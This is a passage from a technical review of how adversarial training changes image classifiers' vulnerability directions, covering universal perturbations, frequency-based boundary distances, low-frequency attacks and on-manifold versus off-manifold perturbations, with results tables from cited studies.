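|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 2.8 | 19.9 | about 7 |
| Adversarial | 11 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| Shared adversarial | 5.9 | 111.7 | 19 |

Ordinary adversarial training raised the universal budget by a factor of 3.1, compared with 4 for image-specific attacks. The shared directions therefore lost no more of their effect than the image-specific ones did. We would expect this if training shrank or replaced the shared directions, and it counts against removal. The claim that training protects better against universal perturbations than against image-specific ones is true of the perturbation size the trained network withstands, but not of its improvement over the standard network.

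Shared adversarial training especially weakened the shared directions, raising the universal budget by a factor of 5.6 and the image-specific budget by a factor of only about 2. The CIFAR-10 table shows a similar contrast: universal adversarial training protects better than PGD training against universal attacks but much less well against image-specific ones. A network can therefore become much less vulnerable to shared patterns while individual images remain easy to attack.

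The Cityscapes comparison has only one network of each kind, and Mummadi and colleagues tested the universal patterns on just 16 images. The budgets are also all upper bounds found by imperfect attacks, so the small drop in the ratio, from 7 to 5.7, may not be meaningful.

### Old patterns on adversarially trained networks

The previous comparison used only new patterns, so it cannot show whether the standard network's own patterns still work. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*. They computed universal perturbations for a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, and added them to images given to other networks, including four ResNet-50s with adversarial training of different strengths.

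The table shows fooling rates for two of the attacks. The first maximises activity in the hidden layers. The second makes the class scores as different as possible from those of the unmodified image.

| Network under attack | Hidden-layer attack | Score attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 (source of the patterns) | 78.5% | 94.8% |
| Standard DenseNet-121 | 30.0% | 69.7% |
| Standard GoogLeNet | 25.0% | 57.5% |
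| ResNet-50, adversarial training, ℓ2 0.1 | 22.8% | 24.9% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training, ℓ2 0.5 | 16.1% | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training, ℓ∞ 0.5 | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training, ℓ∞ 1 | 10.5% | 12.8% |

The ℓ∞ training budgets are presumably on the 0–255 scale, since a change of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 could turn any image grey. If so, the attack is ten to twenty times as large as the ℓ∞ training perturbations, but the old patterns still lost most of their effect.

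Adversarial training accounts for only part of the drop. The hidden-layer pattern fooled a standard GoogLeNet on only 25.0% of images, barely more than the 22.8% for the network with the weakest adversarial training. The pattern depends on the network Weng and colleagues computed it for, so any sufficiently different network might resist it. The score attack is better evidence of adversarial training's effect, because it fooled the two other standard networks on more than half of images but no adversarially trained network on more than 25%.

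In the CaffeNet experiment, random vectors changed 10% of predictions, about the same as the lowest rate in the table. This is only weak evidence that the strongest training made the old patterns no better than noise, because CaffeNet is a standard network and the random vectors were shorter. They had an ℓ2 length of 2,000, while a pattern that changes every pixel value by 10 has a length of about 3,900. Weng and colleagues did not test random patterns, which might change far fewer than 10% of an adversarially trained network's predictions. They also used only one budget. If the old patterns have merely shrunk, they would regain their effect at a larger budget.

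Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, tested a more recent robust network, again with a perturbation computed on a different model. They used CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, to compute a universal perturbation that pushes images into a chosen class. It succeeded on an average of 69.7% of images across standard ImageNet networks, but on only 5.9% for a robust ConvNeXt-L. That is still far above the 0.1% expected if the network's predictions were spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the perturbation may have kept some effect. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have computed a new universal perturbation for a current adversarially trained network.

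### What the surviving patterns look like

Researchers disagree about how adversarial training changes the appearance of universal perturbations. Mummadi and colleagues report that perturbations for a standard CIFAR-10 network look like fine noise, while those for networks with strong shared adversarial training have smoother, even object-like shapes. Shafahi and colleagues report nearly the opposite, with clear geometric shapes and checkerboards for standard networks and little structure for robust ones.

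Different perturbation budgets may explain this. Mummadi and colleagues show the smallest pattern that succeeds against each network, so the patterns for robust networks are much larger. Shafahi and colleagues use the same budget for all networks. Their attacks on the most robust networks mostly fail, and a failed search need not produce a clearly structured pattern.

On Cityscapes, the universal perturbation for the network trained with shared adversarial training visibly contains parts of the target street scene. Mummadi and colleagues explain that an image-specific perturbation can add features of the target and erase features of the original, such as the edges of a windowsill. A universal perturbation has to work on images the attacker has not seen, so it can only add features.

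*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) had already found this resemblance in undefended networks, where the patterns contained local structure resembling the target scene. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) also found that targeted universal perturbations have properties that match human perception and that image-specific ones lack. The patterns that survive adversarial training could therefore be stronger versions of the old ones, as shrinking implies. But any pattern that makes a network predict the same street scene for every photograph is likely to resemble that street, so two unrelated patterns could also look alike.

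The predicted classes are evidence against pure shrinking. On the ImageNet subset, a universal perturbation made the standard network assign nearly all images to the same wrong class, although the attack did not target a class. After ordinary or shared adversarial training, the wrong predictions spread over many more classes. If training had only shrunk the old direction, a larger step along it should still push most images into the same class. The perturbations that still fool the trained networks therefore probably differ at least partly from the old ones.

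Some of these perturbations may also be too large to count as hidden vulnerabilities. The universal budget of 62.5 on Cityscapes is about a quarter of the brightness range. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations for the most robust networks trained with shared adversarial training completely hid a picture of a cat, and Mummadi and colleagues note that a person could not have classified it either. A network fails on such an image because the perturbation has hidden the information it needs, regardless of the perturbation's direction.

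The budgets suggest that networks still have shared directions after ordinary adversarial training, but that larger perturbations are needed to exploit them. The predicted classes suggest that these are not simply the old directions. None of these experiments enlarged a standard network's pattern to the budget that a new pattern needs on the adversarially trained network, so it is uncertain how much of the old direction survives.

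## Low-frequency and high-frequency directions

Researchers have to compute universal perturbations and dominant gradient directions separately for each network, which makes it hard to tell whether two networks are vulnerable in the same directions. Testing every network on the same preset directions avoids this problem. The usual choice is the waves of the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which range from low to high frequency.

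### Cosine waves as a fixed basis

In a row of N pixels, wave k has the value λₖ cos((2n + 1)kπ/2N) at pixel n, where k and n both run from 0 to N − 1. The factor λₖ is √(1/N) for k = 0 and √(2/N) otherwise, so each wave is a vector of length 1. Wave 0 is constant, and the last wave changes sign from each pixel to the next. Multiplying a horizontal wave by a vertical one gives a two-dimensional pattern. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 such patterns in each colour channel, from a uniform change in brightness to something close to a one-pixel checkerboard.

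The patterns are at right angles to one another and together span the whole input space, so rewriting an image in terms of them preserves ℓ2 lengths. It does not preserve ℓ∞ sizes, because the largest pixel change depends on how the patterns add up. An experimenter can choose a block of neighbouring patterns as the subspace V and measure the boundary distance in V for both a standard network and an adversarially trained one.

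### Boundary distances by frequency

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, used this basis to compare standard and adversarially trained networks. They moved a square window along the diagonal of the grid of patterns, from the coarsest to the finest, and measured the boundary distance within it at each step. The window contained 8 × 8 patterns in each colour channel for CIFAR-10 (192 of the 3,072 dimensions) and 16 × 16 for ImageNet (768 of 150,528).

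PGD does not suit this purpose, because it looks for the most harmful perturbation within a fixed budget and not for the shortest one that works. The researchers instead adapted an attack called DeepFool to search within a subspace V:

1. At the current point, approximate the difference between the predicted class's score and each other class's score by a linear function.
2. Project the gradient of each difference onto V.
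3. Find the class whose approximate boundary is nearest within V, and move there.
4. Stop if the predicted class has changed. Otherwise, repeat from the new point.

With two classes, the first step has length m(x)/α, the margin divided by the alignment, and later steps correct for curvature. The total length is an upper bound on the true distance, since a shorter perturbation may exist. The researchers let pixel values leave the 0 to 1 range, so the longest perturbations may not produce valid images. They call the measured length the "margin", but Dohmatob and colleagues use that word for the first-order estimate.

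They trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks themselves, using PGD with an ℓ2 budget for the adversarial training, and took both ImageNet networks from public collections.

| Data and network | ℓ2 training budget | Standard network, unmodified images | Adversarially trained, unmodified images | Adversarially trained, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 2 | 99.35% | 98.32% | 76.01% |
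| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 1 | 93.03% | 82.90% | 54.86% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3 | 76.15% | 57.90% | 35.16% |

In the standard MNIST and ImageNet networks, the boundary was close in the low-frequency blocks and far in the high-frequency ones. In the standard CIFAR-10 network, the distances were much more even. The paper plots these distances but gives almost no numerical values for them.

The pattern comes mostly from the data. When the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks, the short distances on MNIST and ImageNet moved to the high frequencies. The choice of basis also matters. Blocks from a random basis showed no differences in distance on MNIST or CIFAR-10. In *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, Modas (2022) attributes this to all random subspaces of the same dimension having similar boundary distances.

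Adversarial training increased the distances to the decision boundary on all three datasets, most of all in the high-frequency directions. On ImageNet, the standard network's boundary in those directions was already much farther away than the training perturbations could reach, so the training objective did not require it to move.

This result does not by itself rule out pure shrinking, which multiplies every distance by the same factor and so adds most where the boundary was already farthest away. On MNIST and ImageNet, that was in the high frequencies. CIFAR-10 provides firmer evidence against pure shrinking. Its distances were fairly even across frequencies before adversarial training, so the much larger increase in the high frequencies means that those distances also grew by a larger factor. The images with swapped frequencies support this, because swapping clearly reversed the distances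 in adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks but not in standard ones.

On CIFAR-10, the network was vulnerable across the spectrum before adversarial training and mainly in the low frequencies afterward. The high-frequency directions lost more of their effect than shrinking alone would predict, while the low-frequency directions now stand out more than before. This fits Patil and colleagues' finding that adversarial training concentrated CIFAR-10 perturbations in fewer directions. However, the distance in a 192-dimensional block depends mostly on its most sensitive directions, so training could replace one smooth pattern with another without changing that distance much.

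### How a small shift can make a network ignore another direction

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tracked the perturbations that PGD produced while the CIFAR-10 network was training. Almost all of the perturbations' energy, or squared length, was in the low frequencies throughout, yet the boundary moved most in the high frequencies, so the perturbations do not obviously explain this change.

To study how this could happen, the researchers built artificial data with known informative directions. In the simplest case, one of 100 dimensions separated two classes and the other 99 contained only noise. A network with ten hidden layers classified every test point correctly. The table shows the median distance to the decision boundary in different subspaces for this network and for a linear classifier.

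| Subspace | Deep network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The informative direction | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Three random directions at right angles to it | 102 | 193 |
| Three fully random directions | 27.9 | 12.1 |

The deep network had learned to respond very little to the noise. The distances in pure noise are still finite, even for the linear classifier, because in a finite training set some of the noise correlates with the labels by chance. Fully random directions overlap slightly with the informative one, so the boundary looks much closer along them than along the pure noise directions.

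The second dataset had two informative directions, u₁ and u₂. The classes alternated along u₂, with positive points at −60, −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40, and negative points at −50, −30, −10, 10, 30 and 50. The classes differed only slightly along u₁, by an amount set by a parameter ε, which here refers to the size of a feature, not an attacker's budget. The other 98 dimensions were noise.

A network can separate these classes along u₂, using eleven boundaries that are each about 5 from the nearest points, or along u₁, using one boundary that is at most ε from every point.

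The trained network used u₂ and was almost insensitive to u₁ when ε was below 0.2, but it used only u₁ when ε was above 0.5. Moving each training point by about 0.3 along u₁ therefore removed the boundaries along u₂, although no point had moved in that direction. Repeating the training with other random seeds gave the same result. The researchers suggest that training favours classifiers in which points of the same class belong to one connected region, if possible with a straight path between them. At ε = 0.5, such a solution suddenly becomes easy to find.

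This shows that a small shift in one direction can change a network's sensitivity in a perpendicular one. But in this example the shift made the network less robust, moving the nearest boundary from about 5 away to 0.5 or less. Adversarial training should have the opposite effect. An attack that can move points by more than ε along u₁ can erase the difference between the classes in that direction, so a network that withstands it must rely on u₂. The experiment makes the mechanism plausible, but it does not explain why real networks lose sensitivity to high frequencies in particular.

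Modifying very few training images can move the decision boundary. The researchers took a ResNet-18 with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, replaced 100 of its training images with adversarial versions that kept the correct labels, and trained it a little further. The boundary moved much farther from those 100 images in the direction of the original perturbation, but changed far less around 1,000 unmodified images. Accuracy stayed at 90%.

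### Removing high frequencies from the training images

If a network is vulnerable in certain directions because they contain useful information, removing that information should remove the vulnerability. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested this by keeping only the lowest 16 × 16 of the 32 × 32 frequencies in the CIFAR-10 training images. They trained a DenseNet-121 on these smoother images without adversarial perturbations.

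The network became almost insensitive to high frequencies. In the highest-frequency block, the boundary distance was above 5.05 for 95% of test images, about ten times the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy on the original test images was 89.67%, only about 3 points below the standard network's. Training a standard network for a few more epochs on the smooth images had the same effect.

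The standard DenseNet-121 depended heavily on fine detail. Its accuracy fell from 93.03% to 27.45% on smooth images. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 90.05% to 46.99%, and that of a VGG-19 from 89.39% to 61.4%.

These changes are reversible. Another network, trained on a mixture of low-frequency and high-frequency images, classified 57.29% of the high-frequency ones correctly. After 30 more epochs on low-frequency images alone, its accuracy on high-frequency images fell to 10.01%, about the same as guessing. Its boundaries in the high frequencies had disappeared, even though they had not been harming its accuracy on the low-frequency images. Another 30 epochs on the mixture restored both the boundaries and the high-frequency accuracy.

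On MNIST, the researchers removed the lowest frequencies from the training images. A ResNet-18 still reached 98.71% accuracy by using high frequencies that standard networks had ignored. Its decision boundary moved farther from the images in the low frequencies and closer in the high ones. This is a clear case of replacement, but the change in the data caused it, not adversarial training.

The researchers infer that adversarial training works similarly, by hiding some informative features from the network. An anonymous referee for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) noted that the result helps explain why low-frequency attacks had succeeded against adversarially trained networks.

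### Low-frequency attacks on the NeurIPS 2017 defences

The best-known of those attacks come from Sharma, Ding and Brubaker. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, they attacked the best defences from a NeurIPS 2017 competition, using 1,000 ImageNet-style images of 299 × 299 pixels. The competition's ℓ∞ budget was 16/255, four times today's usual ImageNet budget.

The top four entries all used the same adversarially trained network, an Inception-ResNet-v2, and processed the image before classifying it. The winner removed noise with a trained network. The others used random resizing and padding, a set of image transformations, or median smoothing. Sharma and colleagues tested the adversarially trained network alone and with each of these processing steps, and compared it with NASNet, a standard network.

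Their attack was PGD with momentum, in which each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones. They ran it with no frequency restriction and then with only the 128 × 128 lowest-frequency patterns in each colour channel, about 18% of the total.

The table shows the success rates of ten-step attacks that they computed on other networks and then transferred to the two under test.

| Source of the perturbations | All frequencies: standard network | All frequencies: adversarially trained | Low frequencies: standard network | Low frequencies: adversarially trained |
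|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard network | 30% | 9% | 27% | 18% |
| Three standard networks | 70% | 18% | 65% | 46% |
| One adversarially trained network | 7.9% | 7.8% | 39% | 37% |
| Three adversarially trained networks | 19% | 13% | 62% | 60% |

Averaged over the four sources, unrestricted attacks succeeded on 32% of images for the standard network and 12% for the adversarially trained one. Low-frequency attacks succeeded on 48% and 40%. The extra processing steps hardly helped against low-frequency attacks. When attacks were generated using three adversarially trained networks, the winning entry's noise removal cut the success rate of the unrestricted attack from 13% to 5.8%, but the low-frequency attack succeeded on 60% of images with or without it.

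Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defended networks are "roughly as vulnerable" to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. This holds for perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks, which succeeded at similar rates on defended and undefended networks (37% against 39%, and 60% against 62%). But perturbations computed on standard networks succeeded about a third less often on the adversarially trained network. Adversarially trained networks may share weaknesses, which would make perturbations computed on one especially effective against another.

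When the attacker had full access to the target network, low-frequency perturbations again worked about equally well against both networks. The unrestricted attack, however, worked much better against the standard network.

### Whether the two results conflict

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther away at all frequencies, while Sharma and colleagues found that it gives almost no protection at low frequencies. Both results can be true, because the attack success rate at a single large perturbation budget can stay the same even when the distance to the boundary increases. For example, suppose adversarial training raises the typical ℓ2 distance from 4 to 8 at low frequencies and from 20 to 80 at high frequencies, and the attacker can use perturbations of length 24. Low-frequency attacks then succeed on both the standard and the adversarially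 trained network, and high-frequency attacks succeed only on the standard one, even though the low-frequency distance has doubled.

The norms make this explanation more likely. On a 224 × 224 image, a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 16/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 24, eight times the ℓ2 limit of 3 used to train the robust ImageNet network in the first study. A low-frequency perturbation with the same ℓ∞ limit may have a smaller ℓ2 norm, but it can still be far larger than any perturbation used in that training.

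The networks also differed in robustness. The network in the competition entries came from Tramèr and colleagues' work on ensemble adversarial training (2017). This method trains on single-step perturbations, many of them computed on other, fixed networks, and can leave a network with little resistance to PGD. With full access to the network and ten steps, the unrestricted attack in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* fooled it consistently. Its low-frequency weakness is therefore weak evidence about networks trained with a strong attack.

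The training method may have caused part of the weakness. According to a summary by RBC Borealis, the research institute where Sharma and colleagues worked, attack algorithms almost always find high-frequency perturbations, so defences that train on them may remain vulnerable to low-frequency ones. In the CIFAR-10 training by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, however, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency. PGD attacked the current network at every step, so its perturbations could shift to low frequencies where the network was still weak. Perturbations from fixed networks cannot adapt in this way, but nobody appears to have tested whether this accounts for the difference.

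At a budget of 16/255, people can see the low-frequency perturbations but still recognise the image, while unrestricted perturbations of the same ℓ∞ size are hard to see. The low-frequency attacks therefore show a real weakness in the network, but an attacker could not exploit it unnoticed at that budget.

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues is a better comparison for strong adversarial training. Sharma and colleagues also attacked this network at its training budget of ℓ∞ 8/255. It misclassifies 12.9% of images without any attack.

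| Lowest patterns available, per channel | Dimensions | Images misclassified under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (all) | 3,072 | 54.6% |
| 16 × 16 | 768 | 46.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 192 | 37.0% |
| 4 × 4 | 48 | 26.5% |

Sharma and colleagues note that restricting the frequencies only weakens the attack, and infer that the low-frequency problem is specific to large images. But these low frequencies are very effective compared with random directions. The full attack adds about 42 points of error, and a low-frequency attack with a sixteenth of the dimensions still adds 24. The linear law of Godfrey and colleagues predicts that an ℓ∞ attack on 192 random pixel values at this budget would do no better than a full attack with a budget of 0.5/255. So a small set of smooth directions keeps much of its effect even after strong adversarial training, which is evidence against removal. It is uncertain whether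 those directions were equally important before adversarial training without the same measurements on a standard network.

### Differences between datasets

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues made that comparison on three datasets in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021). They sorted the DCT patterns into 64 frequencies and attacked standard and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks one frequency at a time. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for both ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

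On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks were more successful than low-frequency ones against the standard network but less successful against the adversarially trained one. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, adversarial training improved robustness at all frequencies but did not change the overall trend across them.

The CIFAR-10 result looks like replacement, and the ImageNet results look like shrinking. The paper plots the accuracies without stating them, so readers can't calculate whether every frequency improved by the same factor. The attacks also spread slightly beyond their assigned frequencies, because taking the sign of a smooth gradient creates sharp edges.

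Maiya and colleagues also measured which frequencies the highest class score was most sensitive to on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training shifted this sensitivity from high to low frequencies. On the other two datasets, the sensitivity was already in the low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated it further. The results were similar with a VGG-16 network and with ℓ2 attacks. The researchers repeated the measurement after shrinking the larger images and concluded that image size alone did not explain the difference between datasets.

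The datasets differ in which frequencies contain the useful information. When Maiya and colleagues randomly deleted 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies during standard training, accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Evidently, a standard CIFAR-10 network can do well using fine detail, while an ImageNet network needs smooth structure. This agrees with the boundary distances Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found, which were even across frequencies on CIFAR-10 but shortest in the low frequencies on ImageNet.

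The common claim that adversarial training makes a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones therefore holds for CIFAR-10 but is misleading for ImageNet. Maiya and colleagues also trained networks against perturbations in a single frequency band, and each network resisted attacks in the band it was trained on.

### Perturbations against robust networks

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, also found evidence that robust CIFAR-10 networks are weakest in the low frequencies. They trained a ResNet-20 with seven-step PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255 and attacked it with 20-step PGD. They then analyzed the difference between the original and attacked images with the Fourier transform, which also splits an image into waves. The difference was mostly in the low frequencies.

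They then filtered the network's inputs to keep only the lowest frequencies, the central 16 × 16 of the 32 × 32 Fourier components.

| Images | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 76.67% | 74.18% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 43.12% | 46.12% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack, 20 steps | 39.78% | 63.83% |

The filter removed three quarters of the components, but the adversarially trained network's accuracy on unmodified images fell by only 2.5 points. In a similar test by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, standard networks lost between 28 and 66 points. The two tests differ in design, but the gap is large enough to suggest that adversarial training had made the network nearly insensitive to fine detail.

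The filter barely weakened PGD, so the harmful part of those perturbations must have been mostly low-frequency. It weakened the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises a different loss, much more, so some successful perturbations against robust networks depend on high-frequency detail. An attacker who knew about the filter could probably regain some of the lost effectiveness.

Huang and colleagues also measured the ratio of the first layer's average output to its variation across the image. This ratio rose from 1.01 to 2.03 during standard training and from 1.00 to 6.36 during adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's first layer therefore passes on far less variation relative to the average. However, this measure counts only the constant component as low-frequency, so it treats even broad, smooth patterns as high-frequency.

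More recent measurements show a change in the same direction. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) compared PGD perturbations for three CIFAR-10 classifiers. The perturbations for an adversarially trained network had less high-frequency content than those for a standard one. The third classifier had no adversarial training but used features from a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by removing noise. Its perturbations also had little high-frequency content, but it was robust only at small perturbation budgets. Low sensitivity to fine detail is therefore not enough to make a network robust, because attackers can still use low frequencies.

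Some newer models are still vulnerable to high-frequency attacks. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) used PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255 to attack vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The attacks succeeded on 79% of 400 samples when restricted to low frequencies and on 82% when restricted to high frequencies. No comparable success rates by frequency appear to exist for the most robust image classifiers of 2025 and 2026.

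## Directions inside and outside the data's own subspace

The frequency experiments suggest that adversarial training weakens some vulnerability directions far more than others, depending on where the images hold useful information. A more general way to look for this pattern is to separate the directions in which images vary from those in which they hardly vary.

### Moving along the data and away from it

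Setting every pixel at random almost never produces anything like a photograph, because realistic images occupy only a tiny part of the input space. Researchers usually picture this part as a curved surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Small changes that follow this surface, such as turning an animal's head slightly, produce another realistic image and are called on-manifold. Changes that lead away from the surface, such as adding faint noise, are called off-manifold.

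Nobody knows the exact data manifold, so researchers approximate it. They can train a generative model, which turns a short code into an image, and treat its outputs as the manifold. More simply, they can use principal component analysis to find a flat subspace that contains most of the variation between images. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) report in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that 216 of the 3,072 principal components account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 153 of 784 do so for MNIST.

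Attackers usually need much smaller perturbations if they can leave the data manifold. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, ran PGD on CIFAR-10, confining each step either to an approximate manifold or to directions perpendicular to it. The off-manifold examples were much closer to the original image than the on-manifold ones, and only slightly farther away than unrestricted ones. The on-manifold perturbations looked meaningful; one turned a plane into a bird by colouring the plane and shortening its wings. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, also found that ordinary adversarial examples almost always leave the manifold, and that on-manifold ones are significantly harder to find.

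### Why gradients survive where there is no data

Melamed and colleagues proved that a simple network keeps large gradients in directions that its training data never use. Their network has two layers and computes

f(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢᵀx),

where the sum runs over h hidden units. Each weight vector wᵢ starts as random normal numbers with variance 1/d. Each output weight uᵢ is 1/√h or −1/√h, and training does not change it. All the training inputs lie in a linear subspace P, which leaves r dimensions at right angles to P.

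The proof depends on how gradient descent updates wᵢ. The update for a training input x is a multiple of x, so it lies in P. The part of wᵢ outside P therefore keeps its random starting value throughout training. It has no effect on the training loss, because its product with every training input is zero.

These leftover parts still contribute to the input gradient. If a of the h units are active at an input in P, the gradient's component outside P is the sum of a random vectors. With probability at least 1 − e^(−r/16), its length is at least

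√(ar/(2hd)).

With half of the units active and 90% of the dimensions outside P, this guarantees a length of at least 0.47, and the typical length is about 0.67. By a linear estimate, an input with a score of 3 is then about 4.5 from the boundary, compared with a length of √3,072, or about 55, for a typical CIFAR-sized input in this model. Scores for the training points closest to the boundary do not grow much larger than 3, because the loss gradient becomes tiny once the network classifies those points confidently.

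A large gradient alone does not prove that a perturbation works, so Melamed and colleagues also construct one. They add up the outside parts of all the weight vectors, each multiplied by the sign of its output weight. Moving the right way along this sum raises the input to every unit that pushes the score towards the other class and lowers the input to every unit that supports the current one. This holds if r is large enough compared with h, because each unit's weights then overlap much more with themselves than with the sum of all the others. The line is the same for every input in P, so it is a universal direction, but the distance needed varies with the input.

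The guarantee is weak for networks of realistic size. It requires r ≥ 32(h − 1)log(h²d), which at 3,072 dimensions allows at most eight hidden units. The constants are also large. If a quarter of the units are active and push towards the other class, the length of the guaranteed perturbation can be about 48 times the score, so it is shorter than a typical CIFAR-sized input only when the score is about 1 or less. The researchers attribute the limit on hidden units to their method of proof, and the result on the gradient's length has no such limit.

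There are two simple remedies. One is to start with smaller random weights, which leaves a smaller residue outside P. If the starting variance is 1/(2d²) instead of 1/d, the gradient outside P has length at most 1/√d, and the linear estimate of the distance becomes comparable to the length of the input. The other is ℓ2 regularisation, which multiplies all the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ is the penalty strength. The training data counteract this decay only inside P, so with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the weights outside P halve about every 14,000 steps.

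Melamed and colleagues confirmed the first remedy's selective effect in a three-layer network trained on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. When they reduced the first layer's starting weights, PGD attacks needed larger perturbations to change the prediction if they were unrestricted or confined to directions outside the data subspace. The perturbation needed inside the subspace hardly changed.

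Their calculation extends to adversarial training, which they do not analyse. In adversarial training, the update to wᵢ is a multiple of the perturbed input x + δ, and δ has a component outside P that points along or against the outside gradient, whichever raises the loss. As long as the same units stay active, each update then shrinks the outside gradient by a fraction of its size. The scores of unperturbed inputs do not depend on that gradient, so in this model adversarial training can remove the outside directions without reducing accuracy on those inputs.

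### Gradients inside and outside the main components

Real images vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, so a network's weights receive some training signal in nearly all of them. In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) measured the share of the squared gradient in the images' main principal components. In standard CIFAR-10 networks, this share was small before training, peaked after the first epoch, and then declined. The network evidently learns to use directions in which images vary little, so weights left over from initialization cannot fully explain the gradient in those directions.

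The same measurement on adversarially trained networks gives one of the few direct comparisons of alignment with a fixed subspace. The share in the table is the average squared alignment with that subspace, which consists of the top 300 components for CIFAR-10 and the top 400 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 networks were adversarially trained with TRADES.

| Network | Share inside, standard | Share inside, adversarially trained | Growth in perturbation length | Estimated growth inside | Estimated growth outside |
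|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.0% | 41.6% | 7.4 | 2.3 | 9.5 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 44.6% | 6.4 | 2.3 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 2.1% | 14.5% | 6.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 |

The fourth column compares the average lengths of the shortest perturbations that Li and colleagues found without restricting the subspace. The last two columns are estimates calculated from their figures by dividing each length by the alignment, as one would for a linear classifier. These estimates are rough because they combine averages over images and ignore curvature, but in all three pairs of networks, they show that adversarial training moved the boundary about 2.3 times farther away inside the main components and seven to nine times farther away outside them.

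On CIFAR-10, a random set of 300 directions would contain 9.8% of the squared gradient on average. The main components contained less than that in the standard networks and more than four times as much after adversarial training, although attacks within them needed larger perturbations than before. On ImageNet, the main components of the standard networks already contained far more than their random share, which is under 0.3%, and adversarial training increased their share further. The two datasets differed in the same way in the frequency experiments.

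These figures also set a lower limit on the spectral share s_k, the highest such share for any k directions. For the adversarially trained DenseNet, s₃₀₀ must be at least 0.416, more than four times its theoretical minimum, so this network still had dominant directions. It is uncertain whether they were more dominant than the standard network's, because that network's top 300 gradient directions may have overlapped little with the images' main components.

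### On-manifold attacks after adversarial training

If adversarial training mostly protects the directions outside the data, attacks that stay close to the data should still work well. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* that they do, and that adversarial training neglects on-manifold directions.

The theoretical argument uses two normally distributed classes with opposite means and the same covariance matrix. The matrix's eigenvalue λ for each principal direction is the variance in that direction. The classifier fits a mean and a covariance to the data, and its loss measures how improbable a point is under the fitted distribution. A small step in a direction with almost no variance therefore raises the loss greatly, and if the variance is zero, the increase has no limit. As a result, the attacker concentrates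 on the directions where the data vary least.

To fit the attacked points, adversarial training has to increase the fitted variance in each direction. In a slightly modified version of the problem, the fitted variance grows by a factor of

1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/(Lλ) + 1/4),

where L is a number that falls as the attacker's budget grows. For L = 1, a direction with a variance of 10 grows by a factor of only 1.2, while one with a variance of 0.01 grows by a factor of about 110. The classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance. Adversarial training therefore makes it rely about 110 times less on the low-variance direction but hardly changes its use of the high-variance one.

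This shows how a training method that treats all directions alike can affect them very differently. But the loss in this model measures how unusual a point looks, not whether it is misclassified, and a perturbation can make a point look extremely unusual without moving it towards the other class. The classifier is also linear, so training can rotate its single gradient direction but cannot remove it.

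Xiao and colleagues approximated the manifold of real images in two ways. In one, the generative attack, they perturbed the code that a generative model turns into an image, using variational autoencoders for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a StyleGAN for ImageNet. The table shows the accuracy of standard networks and of networks adversarially trained with PGD.

| Data and training | Unmodified images | PGD on pixels | PGD on the generative code |
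|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet, standard | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
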